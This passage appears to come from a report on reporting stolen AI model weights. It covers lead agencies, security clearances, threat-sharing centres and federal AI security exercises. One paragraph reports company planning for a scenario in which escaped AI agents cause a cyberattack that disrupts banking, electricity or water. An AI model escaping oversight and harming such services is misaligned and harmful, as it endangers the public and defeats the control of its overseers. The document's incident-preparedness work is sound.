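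Developers also need to know which agency to tell first. Industry experts told Mitch and colleagues that the number of agencies contacting companies causes confusion, and that the information the government shares is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency for AI laboratories. They mention CAISI as a candidate but think CISA or the NSA might be better suited to work involving intelligence.

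They also suggest giving security clearances to some laboratory staff, so that an intelligence service could tell them about a theft directly. A cleared employee would hear more than a declassified summary would contain, but couldn't freely repeat it to the colleagues who might have to search the logs. The company would need a secure room for such briefings, and newer laboratories may not have one.

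They also propose an industry centre for sharing threat information, possibly inside an existing one for information technology companies. A second, broader group could include chip makers and service providers, which would help if the thief got in through a supplier, as at Fireworks. But Mitch and colleagues note that companies made little use of many earlier government platforms, and that too much information can obscure important warnings.

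Exercises could show whether any of these arrangements would work. The first federal one for AI security incidents took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). More than 50 people from agencies and companies took part, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. The blog's account of the scenario mentions phishing messages written with AI and an employee tricked into downloading a malicious model, but not a theft of weights. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise and a plan to use the lessons in a playbook for handling AI security incidents, which CISA published in January 2025.

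Companies are rehearsing on their own too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives were planning for the aftermath of a major AI incident. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes the main scenario as a cyberattack that disrupts services such as banking, electricity or water, caused by escaped AI agents or by someone misusing an available model. Much of the planning concerns the political reaction and the laws that might follow. OpenAI says its teams also hold exercises on a range of scenarios. These preparations could help a company deal with journalists after a theft, but they don't settle whom it should tell first.

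None of these published arrangements sets a deadline for telling anyone about stolen weights. A more useful exercise would begin with a suspicious transfer that might have been a complete model. After a few days, officials could ask for another month of silence, and then a reporter could call. The organisers could time how long the company took to reach the FBI, the other laboratories and its board, and check whether it could do so without using its own email.
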